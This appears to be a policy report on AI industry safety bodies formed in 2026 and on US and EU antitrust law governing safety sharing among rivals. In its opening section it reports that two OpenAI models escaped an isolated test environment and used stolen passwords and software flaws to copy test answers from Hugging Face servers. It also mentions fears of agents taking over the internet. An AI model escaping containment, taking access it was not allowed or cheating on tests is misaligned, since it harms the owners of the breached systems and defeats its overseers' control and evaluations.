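Mistral reacted to a closed programme by starting a rival project. In Bloch's model, companies left out of the main association similarly form a second one. AI companies founded or planned several new bodies between July and December 2026, and their membership offers a rough check on that prediction.

### A proposal, a break-in and an alliance

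On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). He wanted it to resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. ETV Bharat reports that he was open to either a partnership with the government or an industry-run body.

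FINRA has two features that an AI body might lack. Nearly every firm that sells shares to the American public must join, so a broker can't avoid the rules by staying out. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, reviews FINRA's rules, which makes it harder for large members to write a rule that merely keeps out a competitor.

A week after the proposal, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. The models used stolen passwords and previously unknown software flaws to copy test answers from the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nvidia and its partners launched the Open Secure AI Alliance six days later, on 27 July. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) puts the number of founders at about two dozen, fewer than the 37 in Raj's report. The Alliance had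 more than 120 members by 4 August, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined.

That growth is weak evidence about AI developers, because many of the members don't compete with OpenAI. For example, BlackRock manages investments and Visa processes payments. These companies are more likely to use AI agents or be attacked by them than to build a frontier model.

The Alliance's main proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), drafted by Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat. It would work as follows:

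1. An organisation confidentially reports a security incident, a misbehaving AI agent or a near miss.
2. The Alliance analyses the report and warns the parties affected.
3. It looks for safety controls that keep failing across its membership.
4. It recommends improvements based on the incidents.

The second step could spare whoever discovers a flaw from writing to each affected company separately. SAFE could also collect information about models whose developers don't take part. For instance, Hugging Face could report an attack by an OpenAI model. But a victim sees only what happened on its own servers, so it can't explain why the model left its test environment, which is what another developer would most need to know.

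Much of SAFE's effect on outsiders depends on whom the Alliance would count as an affected party. If it warned every company with the same weakness, outsiders would get the most important benefit of membership without joining. If it warned only members, SAFE would be a selective sharing arrangement that did not include the three leading developers. In August, SAFE was still a draft open for public comment.

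Members have also contributed software, which may help outsiders sooner. Microsoft offered PyRIT, a toolkit for finding weaknesses in AI systems, and Amazon offered a language for controlling what a program may access. But both companies had published these tools before the Alliance existed, so the contributions help outsiders only if the Alliance maintains the tools better or makes them easier to combine.

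### Amodei's call to slow down together

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve its models more slowly. He worried that AI had begun to accelerate its own development, and that within six to twelve months a more capable version of the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

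Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access like an employee's. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the speed of AI progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

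The second step includes a limit on speed, which would let outsiders catch up, whereas sharing safety material such as jailbreaks may help members pull ahead. Suppose the leaders are eight months ahead of an outsider and agree to spend a year on progress that would normally take six months. If the outsider keeps its old pace, their lead shrinks by six months, to two.

The outsider benefits commercially, but the public may not. The leaders have spent the extra time on safety, while the outsider's model has become nearly as capable without the same precautions. This gives the leaders new safety and commercial reasons to want the outsider under the same rules. Amodei argues that coordination would let developers do safety work without giving up their commercial advantage, but they would keep that advantage only over competitors that also slow down.

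Developers such as Mistral and Cohere could in principle take part in the second step because they are based in democracies, but Chinese developers would have to rely on the third. In his November follow-up, Amodei welcomed a White House agreement with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. If both governments passed it on, a warning sent through such a hotline could reach a Chinese developer that no company group would admit.

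The first step matters because an agreement to slow down is hard to keep if no party can check whether the others are complying. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. If so, even two companies that want to slow down may struggle to reassure each other, and neither would learn anything about an outsider that admits no evaluators.

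Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk publicly supported Amodei's call. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Musk also suggested that competing developers test each other's models before release. That would go further than OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 exercise, which covered only publicly released models. In an industry-wide version, competitors would also check outsiders' models for flaws, although a small developer might hesitate to let a much larger one examine an unreleased product.

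### The planned Standards Authority

On 24 September, The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to found a standards body without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The three companies had first wanted federal involvement, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

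There was no public sign by early December that the Authority had launched, so it is best treated as a plan. OpenAI has confirmed that the three companies are working together, but most of the details come from unnamed people. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives a fuller account of the proposed functions:

- supporting tests by third parties before a developer releases a model;
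- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- turning the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices;
- setting qualifications for independent auditors.

The working group was still discussing whether the Authority should test models itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does this, but some people in the industry think it lacks the money and expertise to keep up. The companies had also not decided how membership would work, and reports don't explain how the Authority would enforce its standards.

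These gaps make it impossible to say whether the Authority would be a selective sharing arrangement. It would be if developers sent their incident reports only to other members. If the Authority published the lessons, or sent them to every developer with a similar model, outsiders could benefit from the reports without having a say in the rules.

People familiar with the plan don't expect Meta or many open-source developers to be in the first round of evaluations. The Authority would set benchmarks to decide which models need evaluating, so these developers could come under its standards later if their models became capable enough. Starting with the most capable models makes sense, since they can do the most damage, but it could leave out developers that take fewer precautions.

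Suppose three leading developers each have a 2% risk of a serious accident and three others each have a 4% risk. If the accidents are independent, the risk of at least one is about 16.7%. Testing that halves the risk of each leader lowers this to 14.2%, while testing that halves the risk of each of the other three lowers it to 11.4%. These numbers are invented, and the leaders may well be the riskier group, but exempting the others from testing doesn't necessarily benefit the public.

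Timing is especially important for open models, because a developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. An Authority would need to test these models before release if they looked likely to cross the threshold, since waiting until they proved dangerous would be too late to prevent their spread.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, five days after the report about the Authority, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised four layers of checks: internal controls on their models, a team to verify that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to supervise the other three. President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but Hindustan Times notes that nobody can enforce it in court.

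The Accord deals mainly with what each company does on its own. Its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, is based on the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This probably helps explain why Zuckerberg could sign it soon after rejecting industry-wide coordination. Signatories don't promise to send each other jailbreaks or incident reports, so outsiders miss no safety material by staying out.

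The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and these meetings matter more to outsiders. The six companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and set their first deadlines. The table is based on Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| What each signatory promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
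| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. The January standards are internal, so the six companies could produce six different ones. An outsider would then have no single standard to meet, but its customers couldn't easily compare the signatories with each other or with anyone else.

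The companies will be hiring auditors before anyone has agreed on who is qualified. The planned Authority would certify auditors, but it probably won't be operating by the Accord's deadline. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord specifies neither a common auditor nor a testing method. A company could therefore meet the deadline with either a demanding auditor or a lenient one. If the Authority later based its rules on what these first auditors did, the signatories' choices in December could shape the standard for everyone.

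The deadline could also make auditors scarce. Suppose eight teams in the world can properly audit a frontier model, and each can handle one large client at a time. Once the six signatories have each hired one, only two are left for all other developers, who might have to wait or pay more even though nobody meant to exclude them. This would resemble trade diversion, although new firms would probably start offering audits if demand lasted.

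### Whether the outsiders formed a second group

The table shows the status of seven AI model developers in the four arrangements. The Forum's membership is as of June, and the Alliance's as of its first days in July and August. SpaceX owns xAI.

| Company | Frontier Model Forum | Planning the Authority | Open Secure AI Alliance | Signed the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
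| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceX | No | No | Yes | Yes |

At first sight, the prediction of a second group seems correct. The three companies planning the Authority are the three that had not joined the Alliance, and the other four are all Alliance members. A model in which companies sort themselves into two rival associations would produce this pattern.

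The order of events fits less well, because the Alliance launched two months before news of the Authority's design came out, when the Authority could not yet have turned any company away. Hassabis had already made his proposal, but it was for a body covering the whole industry. The Hugging Face break-in is a more likely trigger, especially since Hugging Face helped draft SAFE. Nvidia and SpaceX were outside the Frontier Model Forum, so they might have wanted an alternative to it, but Microsoft and Amazon were already members.

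The two sides also work together a lot. Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, three of SAFE's five main drafters, were among the first partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. So were the Linux Foundation, which published the SAFE proposal, and Microsoft, Amazon and Palo Alto Networks. These organisations had early access to one of the industry's most sensitive models, so Anthropic had hardly shut them out.

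Commercial interests may explain the split better than exclusion does. Nvidia sells chips to all kinds of companies and benefits when many of them can build and run AI safely. Cybersecurity firms want to sell protection against any developer's misbehaving agents. OpenAI and Anthropic make most of their money from models they keep on their own servers, so shared open-source tools may matter less to them. The three leaders may also have chosen not to join the Alliance, which grew to several times its original size in its first week and didn't appear to be turning companies away.

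Mistral and Cohere, which are outside the Frontier Model Forum, joined a safety agreement without needing a rival group. According to BetaKit, they signed the Paris call in November with Forum members OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories promised, among other things, to shut down systems that go wrong. The call is weaker than a membership agreement because it is unclear how anyone would enforce it.

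The events of 2026 are weak evidence for the prediction. The evidence would be stronger if a developer applied to the Authority, was refused, and then joined or founded a competing exchange.

Even if the two groups are not rivals, having two incident exchanges could make both less useful. Suppose each exchange investigates a failure once it has received five reports of it. Eight companies see their agents bypass the same control, and four report it to one exchange and four to the other. Neither exchange investigates, although a single exchange would have done so after the fifth report. The exchanges could avoid this by using the same categories and sharing the number of reports in each, without revealing who sent them. Microsoft and Amazon are in a good position to suggest this because they belong to both the Alliance and the Forum.

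### Objections from outside and what has happened so far

The most direct complaint about the planned Authority is that it could become a barrier to entry. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear it would keep competitors, particularly open-source developers, from helping to write the standards. Leaving those developers out of the first round of evaluations would spare them the cost of complying, but it wouldn't resolve this complaint, because they could come under the rules a year later without having had a vote on them.

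The cost of complying could be a heavy burden for a small company. A $5 million annual audit would take 0.05% of revenue from a company with sales of $10 billion, but 10% from one with sales of $50 million. Some developers could also find a rule impossible to follow. If a rule requires dangerous flaws to be repaired within a week, a developer may be able to comply when its chatbot runs on its own servers, but it cannot repair copies that users have downloaded.

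Not every such rule is unfair, though, because an open model with a dangerous flaw is harder to fix. A standard that ignored this would favour open developers and put the public at greater risk. A better rule might require more testing before release instead of repairs afterwards. Open developers are the most likely to propose workable rules of this kind, which is a good reason to include them in the drafting. Not all of them reject common commitments, since Mistral lets people download many of its models and signed the Paris call.

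Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, raised a similar worry. He said the leading developers' request for an antitrust waiver, alongside their lobbying for new regulations, could look like "moat digging", an attempt to protect their position from competitors. Ferguson is also a vice chairman of the task force that agreed the Accord's deadlines, so at least one official at those meetings has reason to watch for rules that merely protect the signatories.

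Meta and Nvidia objected to coordination itself rather than to being left out of it. Zuckerberg argued that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace, and that each should be responsible for its own products. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called safety an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves and warned that regulation could slow innovation. 李 reports that their public opposition helped stall the White House's plan for a joint body. If so, two companies outside the plan contributed to the outcome critics now complain about, a standards body that answers only to its founders.

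Zuckerberg's argument is persuasive for failures that customers notice, because a company loses business when its chatbot works badly. It is weaker for incidents like the one at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers. OpenAI was embarrassed, but it did not bear all of the harm. Although the incentives failed to prevent this break-in, the damage was small, so the incident does not show that they would fail to prevent a catastrophe.

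Other critics think self-regulation is too weak. Bill Gates said in September that it was not enough for AI. A person who had been involved in the Frontier Model Forum's work told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new institution, which doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Amodei seems to share some of this scepticism. He called the Accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and in his November essay he proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of development.

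A law would require every developer above its threshold to follow the same rules, so an outsider couldn't gain ground by skipping a test. Outsiders would also have a chance to argue their case to elected officials instead of to their competitors. But legislators often borrow existing industry standards, and the Accord allows for its measures to become law. Rules that six companies write for themselves in January could therefore bind a developer that had no part in writing them.

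So far, the disadvantage for outsiders has been a lack of influence. Microsoft and Amazon were represented at the White House in September but didn't sign the Accord, and the task force set the December deadlines with only the signatories. Those two companies could presumably have signed, but a small developer that was never invited probably couldn't have.

The other costs are still predictions. The Authority hasn't certified an auditor or refused a member, and the Accord's internal standards aren't due until the end of January. There is no documented case of a developer losing a customer, failing an audit or missing a warning because of any of the new bodies. The benefits are mostly predictions too. The Alliance has published a proposal for SAFE but no results, and the Accord's signatories have promised audits but not completed them.

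## Court cases and competition law on sharing among rivals

The AI bodies founded or planned in 2026 have hardly begun work, but courts and competition authorities have dealt with similar arrangements for decades. In two cases, car makers cooperated on technology to reduce pollution and then, according to the authorities, agreed not to use it as early or as well as they could. Other cases involve groups that shut out competitors.

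### American car makers and smog

In 1955, American car makers agreed to license each other's patents on pollution-control devices without charging royalties. In January 1969, the Justice Department sued their trade association and four of the companies, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. The department alleged that they had also agreed to install new devices only on dates that suited all of them. For example, their California cars already had a valve that sends leaking engine gases back to be burned, but they allegedly delayed fitting it in other states until the 1963 models, although it could have been ready a year earlier.

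When rivals license their devices to each other for free and introduce them on a common date, they lose most of their reason to hurry. A company that invents a better device can't use it to win customers, because its competitors will get it at the same time, and a company that does no research needn't fear falling behind.

Outsiders ended one of the delays. California required exhaust devices on new cars once the state had approved at least two, and the car makers said theirs couldn't be ready before the 1967 models. In June 1964, the state approved four devices from independent manufacturers. Within months, the car makers announced that they would fit their own devices to the 1966 models. The independent manufacturers gained little, because the car makers didn't buy from them. AMF, one of the independent manufacturers, later sued, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1979 that it had waited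 too long.

An independent evaluator or the maker of an open-source filter could do the same for AI by showing a regulator that a safeguard the leading developers call impractical already works. A sharing group that takes away such an outsider's customers could therefore make its own members less safe too.

The car makers settled in 1969 without a trial, a fine or an admission of guilt, so the government never had to prove its allegations. The settlement ended the patent agreement and restricted exchanges of unpublished research and joint statements to regulators. It also required the companies to license the patents free of charge to anyone who asked, a benefit previously limited to members.

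### German car makers and diesel exhaust

The European Commission's decision of July 2021 is better evidence, because the companies admitted what they had done. From 2009 to 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about AdBlue, a liquid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. Using more of it makes the exhaust cleaner but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills.

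The companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and they exchanged estimates of how much liquid their cars would use. Each could then be fairly sure that no other would advertise a car much cleaner than the law required, though all of them had the technology to build one.

The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing, because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission reduced the fines by a fifth because it had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development. The decision doesn't show how much extra pollution the agreement caused, because the Commission didn't have to measure it.

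The Commission told the companies that other parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including a standard filler neck for the tank, quality standards for the liquid and joint work on dosing software. AI developers could draw a similar line. A common format for reporting flaws is like the filler neck, and a shared filter is like the dosing software, but an agreement not to test any model for more than four weeks is like the agreement on tank sizes. A shared minimum of four weeks would carry much less legal risk, as long as any member could test for longer and tell its customers so.

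The German case harmed the public but probably not outside car makers, since they could compete against diesels that were dirtier than necessary. An outsider's profits are therefore a poor guide to whether a sharing arrangement is safe.

### When a group has to admit a competitor

Under US law, a single company can usually refuse to help a competitor. Competitors acting together have less freedom, as the Supreme Court held in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945). The Associated Press was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers that exchanged news and withheld it from everyone else. A newspaper that competed with no member could join easily, but if a competing member objected, the applicant had to win a majority vote and pay 10% of the total regular fees its competitors in the group had paid since 1900. The members used these rules to turn down the *Chicago Sun*.

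The Court struck down the rules by five votes to three, even though newspapers could buy news from other agencies. It didn't order the cooperative to admit everyone. The members could still set standards for applicants, but they could no longer consider whether an applicant would compete with them.

*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) made it harder for an excluded company to win an antitrust suit. About 100 office-supply shops ran a joint wholesaler, and in 1978 they expelled one without a hearing. The expelled shop could still buy at the same prices but lost its share of the profits, roughly $10,000 a year. The Supreme Court said judges should condemn an exclusion automatically only if the group has market power or controls something that competitors need to compete effectively. Otherwise they should apply the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits of an agreement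 between rivals against its harm to competition.

In 1994, a federal appeals court applied the rule of reason and allowed Visa to exclude Sears. Sears already had a successful competing card, Discover, and the court found no evidence that excluding Sears harmed consumers.

The table applies these rulings to invented groups of AI developers. A judge could see some of the cases differently.

| What the group shares | Whom it refuses | Likely result |
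|---|---|---|
| Three small developers exchange jailbreaks | Another small developer | The group wins, because it has no market power |
| The leading developers exchange jailbreaks | A close competitor, because it might take their customers | Uncertain, because the competitor can still sell a chatbot without the reports |
| The leading developers control the only safety certificate that banks accept | The same competitor | The competitor has a strong case |
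| The leading developers exchange tests for weapons knowledge | A developer with poor security | The group probably wins, because it has a good reason |

Under these rulings, missing a warning isn't enough to give an outsider an antitrust claim. Suppose the competitor in the second row keeps all its customers, but somebody uses its unrepaired chatbot to make a poison. The exclusion has increased overall risk without harming competition, so antitrust law offers no obvious remedy.

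Groups can also exclude a competitor through a safety standard. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to stop an influential fire-safety code from approving plastic pipes. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic at its annual meeting. The proposal to approve plastic pipes failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies argued that plastic was a fire hazard, but the Supreme Court refused to give them immunity from antitrust law. A standards body for AI would need voting rules that prevent companies from deciding safety questions by recruiting voters.

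### How US law treats safety sharing

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide customers or limit output, and they judge most others under the rule of reason. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, by the legal scholar Nicholas Felstead, concludes that courts would probably allow developers to test each other's models and exchange incident reports. Exchanging release dates or prices is riskier, according to the paper, because it could help companies avoid competing.

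An agreement to pause development is the hardest case, because it looks like an agreement to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement. A company that pauses on its own takes little legal risk, but its competitors can overtake it.

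Public safety is also a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Developers could argue instead that sharing jailbreaks gives customers a better product, which fits the rule of reason more easily. That second argument is weaker if most of the benefit goes to people who have never bought anything from an AI company.

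The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) gives some kinds of cooperation extra protection. Courts must judge contracts for joint research under the rule of reason, and partners that notify the government owe a successful plaintiff only its actual losses, rather than the usual three times that amount. The act could cover two developers that sign a contract to design a safety test together. It doesn't cover agreements to restrict output, and it is less useful for a researcher who wants to warn a counterpart at another company immediately.

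The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats for security purposes. Information about a jailbreak that makes an AI agent leak a customer's passwords might qualify, but information about one that produces instructions for a nerve agent probably wouldn't. The exemption is temporary. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it in November and later extended it to 30 September 2026. Anyone relying on it after that date would have to check that Congress has renewed it again.

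Neither act requires the companies it protects to share anything with outsiders.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used to publish guidelines on cooperation between competitors, including "safety zones" for arrangements that the agencies would normally leave alone, such as a research project with at least three independent competitors. The leading AI developers might not have qualified, because few others do comparable work. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and began a public inquiry about a replacement on 23 February 2026, as the American Action Forum reports. CEI, a free-market research group, was among those that asked for the replacement to cover AI safety.

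In August 2026, Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* noted that the antitrust agencies still hadn't issued any guidance on AI security. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, but the review often takes months. Guidance wouldn't fully protect companies either, because customers, competitors and states can all sue.

### The dispute over a waiver

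Felstead argued for more protection in the 2025 paper and again in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), on the grounds that cautious lawyers may block useful cooperation even if a court would eventually allow it. Felstead suggests an exemption like the one for cyber threats, new guidelines that protect safety research, and a change to the NCRPA to allow temporary pauses in response to specific dangers.

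A hypothetical example shows how a small legal risk could have this effect. Suppose sharing a jailbreak report prevents $50,000 of harm to the public and $5,000 of harm to the company that shares it. If the company's lawyers see a one in 10,000 chance of a lawsuit that would cost $100 million, the expected cost of sharing is $10,000. That is more than the company's own $5,000 benefit, so it keeps the report to itself, even though the total benefit of sharing would have exceeded the expected cost.

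There is some evidence that antitrust concerns make AI developers cautious about sharing. According to Just Security, the Frontier Model Forum's director testified that these concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter adversarial distillation, although they had discussed how to detect it. Just Security also argues that legal uncertainty is worse for startups, which have less money for lawyers. However, the article recommends an exemption that its own writers had drafted in an earlier version. Companies also have commercial reasons not to help each other.

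Antitrust law is less of an obstacle to publishing a report than to exchanging it in a private group, because a company can publish without an agreement with a competitor. An antitrust waiver would reduce that difference, so companies could start sharing some reports privately instead of publishing them.

In September 2026, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported a much broader request from the industry, for an exemption that would let AI companies coordinate a slowdown.

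Business Today reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't need a waiver to work together on safety. He compared their work to the aviation industry, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). This is a change of emphasis, since Just Security lists OpenAI among the companies that had spent years asking the government to act on the problem.

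Officials mostly agree with Lehane. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) says that President Trump nominated Adam Candeub in July to lead the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. Stanley Woodward was running the division in September and said that any leading developer with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The department was reportedly considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, is suspicious of the request, but Felstead notes that he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, so he may be more open to new guidelines than to an exemption.

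PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* says that lawmakers and some smaller technology companies share Ferguson's worry about entrenching the largest developers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a November survey of antitrust experts, found that most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that reduce competition, as the steel-pipe makers did.

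Both sides have a point, because they are often discussing different kinds of cooperation. Existing law seems to leave plenty of room for developers to exchange jailbreaks and test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 without an antitrust exemption. A coordinated slowdown is legally much riskier, and one has already led to a lawsuit.

On 18 September, paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down when their leaders endorsed Amodei's essay, and that subscribers will get less for their money. The plaintiffs will have to prove that the public endorsements amounted to an agreement. Outside developers are unlikely to bring such a case because they benefit commercially when the leading developers slow down.

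### What outsiders would get

The table compares the main proposals. None includes even the modest duty in GATT's Article XXIV not to raise barriers against outsiders.

| Proposal | What companies could do | What they would owe outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Felstead's change to the NCRPA | Pause development for a limited time | A transparent process, but no safety material |
| The Schiff–Banks bill in Congress | Exchange security information and coordinate delays | No boycotts when exchanging information, but no duty to share it |
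| Anthropic's waiver | Hold certain safety conversations | Not specified |
| OpenAI's position | Whatever the law already allows | Whatever the existing rulings on exclusion require |

The bill is the only one of these with a full legal text. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced it in July as the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would protect companies that work together against listed dangers, such as AI that helps build weapons or escapes human control. The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of their conduct had another purpose.

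That test matters for adversarial distillation, which both costs American developers money and creates security risks. The bill covers distillation by companies controlled by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, if the distillation seriously threatens national security. Two developers that exchanged lists of suspicious accounts mainly to protect their revenue wouldn't qualify.

The ban on boycotts applies only to exchanges of information, not to coordinated delays. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a delay, but the department would have to keep the notice secret. An outsider whose system had the same dangerous flaw might therefore never learn why its competitors had stopped.

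The bill would also let the government ask a court to stop conduct that was reasonably likely to increase the listed dangers overall, even if the companies acted in good faith. The government could in principle use this power if members fixed a flaw and attackers moved to an outsider's chatbot. But the conduct would also have to violate antitrust law, and failing to warn an outsider usually doesn't.

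The bill's sponsors could require members to send a report to every affected developer once they have fixed their own models, unless sending it would create a serious security risk. This would give outsiders the warnings they need most without forcing the group to admit them.

Supporters of the AI antitrust exemption tried to attach it to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Congress had not yet released the final text in early December (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

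The NCRPA already sets stricter conditions for standards bodies, protecting them only if they are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. The planned Standards Authority would have to meet those conditions to qualify, and even then the act would protect the Authority but not the companies taking part. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls the act's protection for a coordinated slowdown only partial.

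The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors similarly treat a standard as normally lawful if any competitor can help write it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow it, and everyone can use it on fair terms. A group that wanted to use its safety test in Europe would therefore have good reason to let outsiders help write it, even if the group kept the test's dangerous questions secret. Legal 500 reports that the Commission also adopted guidance in 2026 on how dominant companies may treat competitors, but it isn't specific to AI safety.
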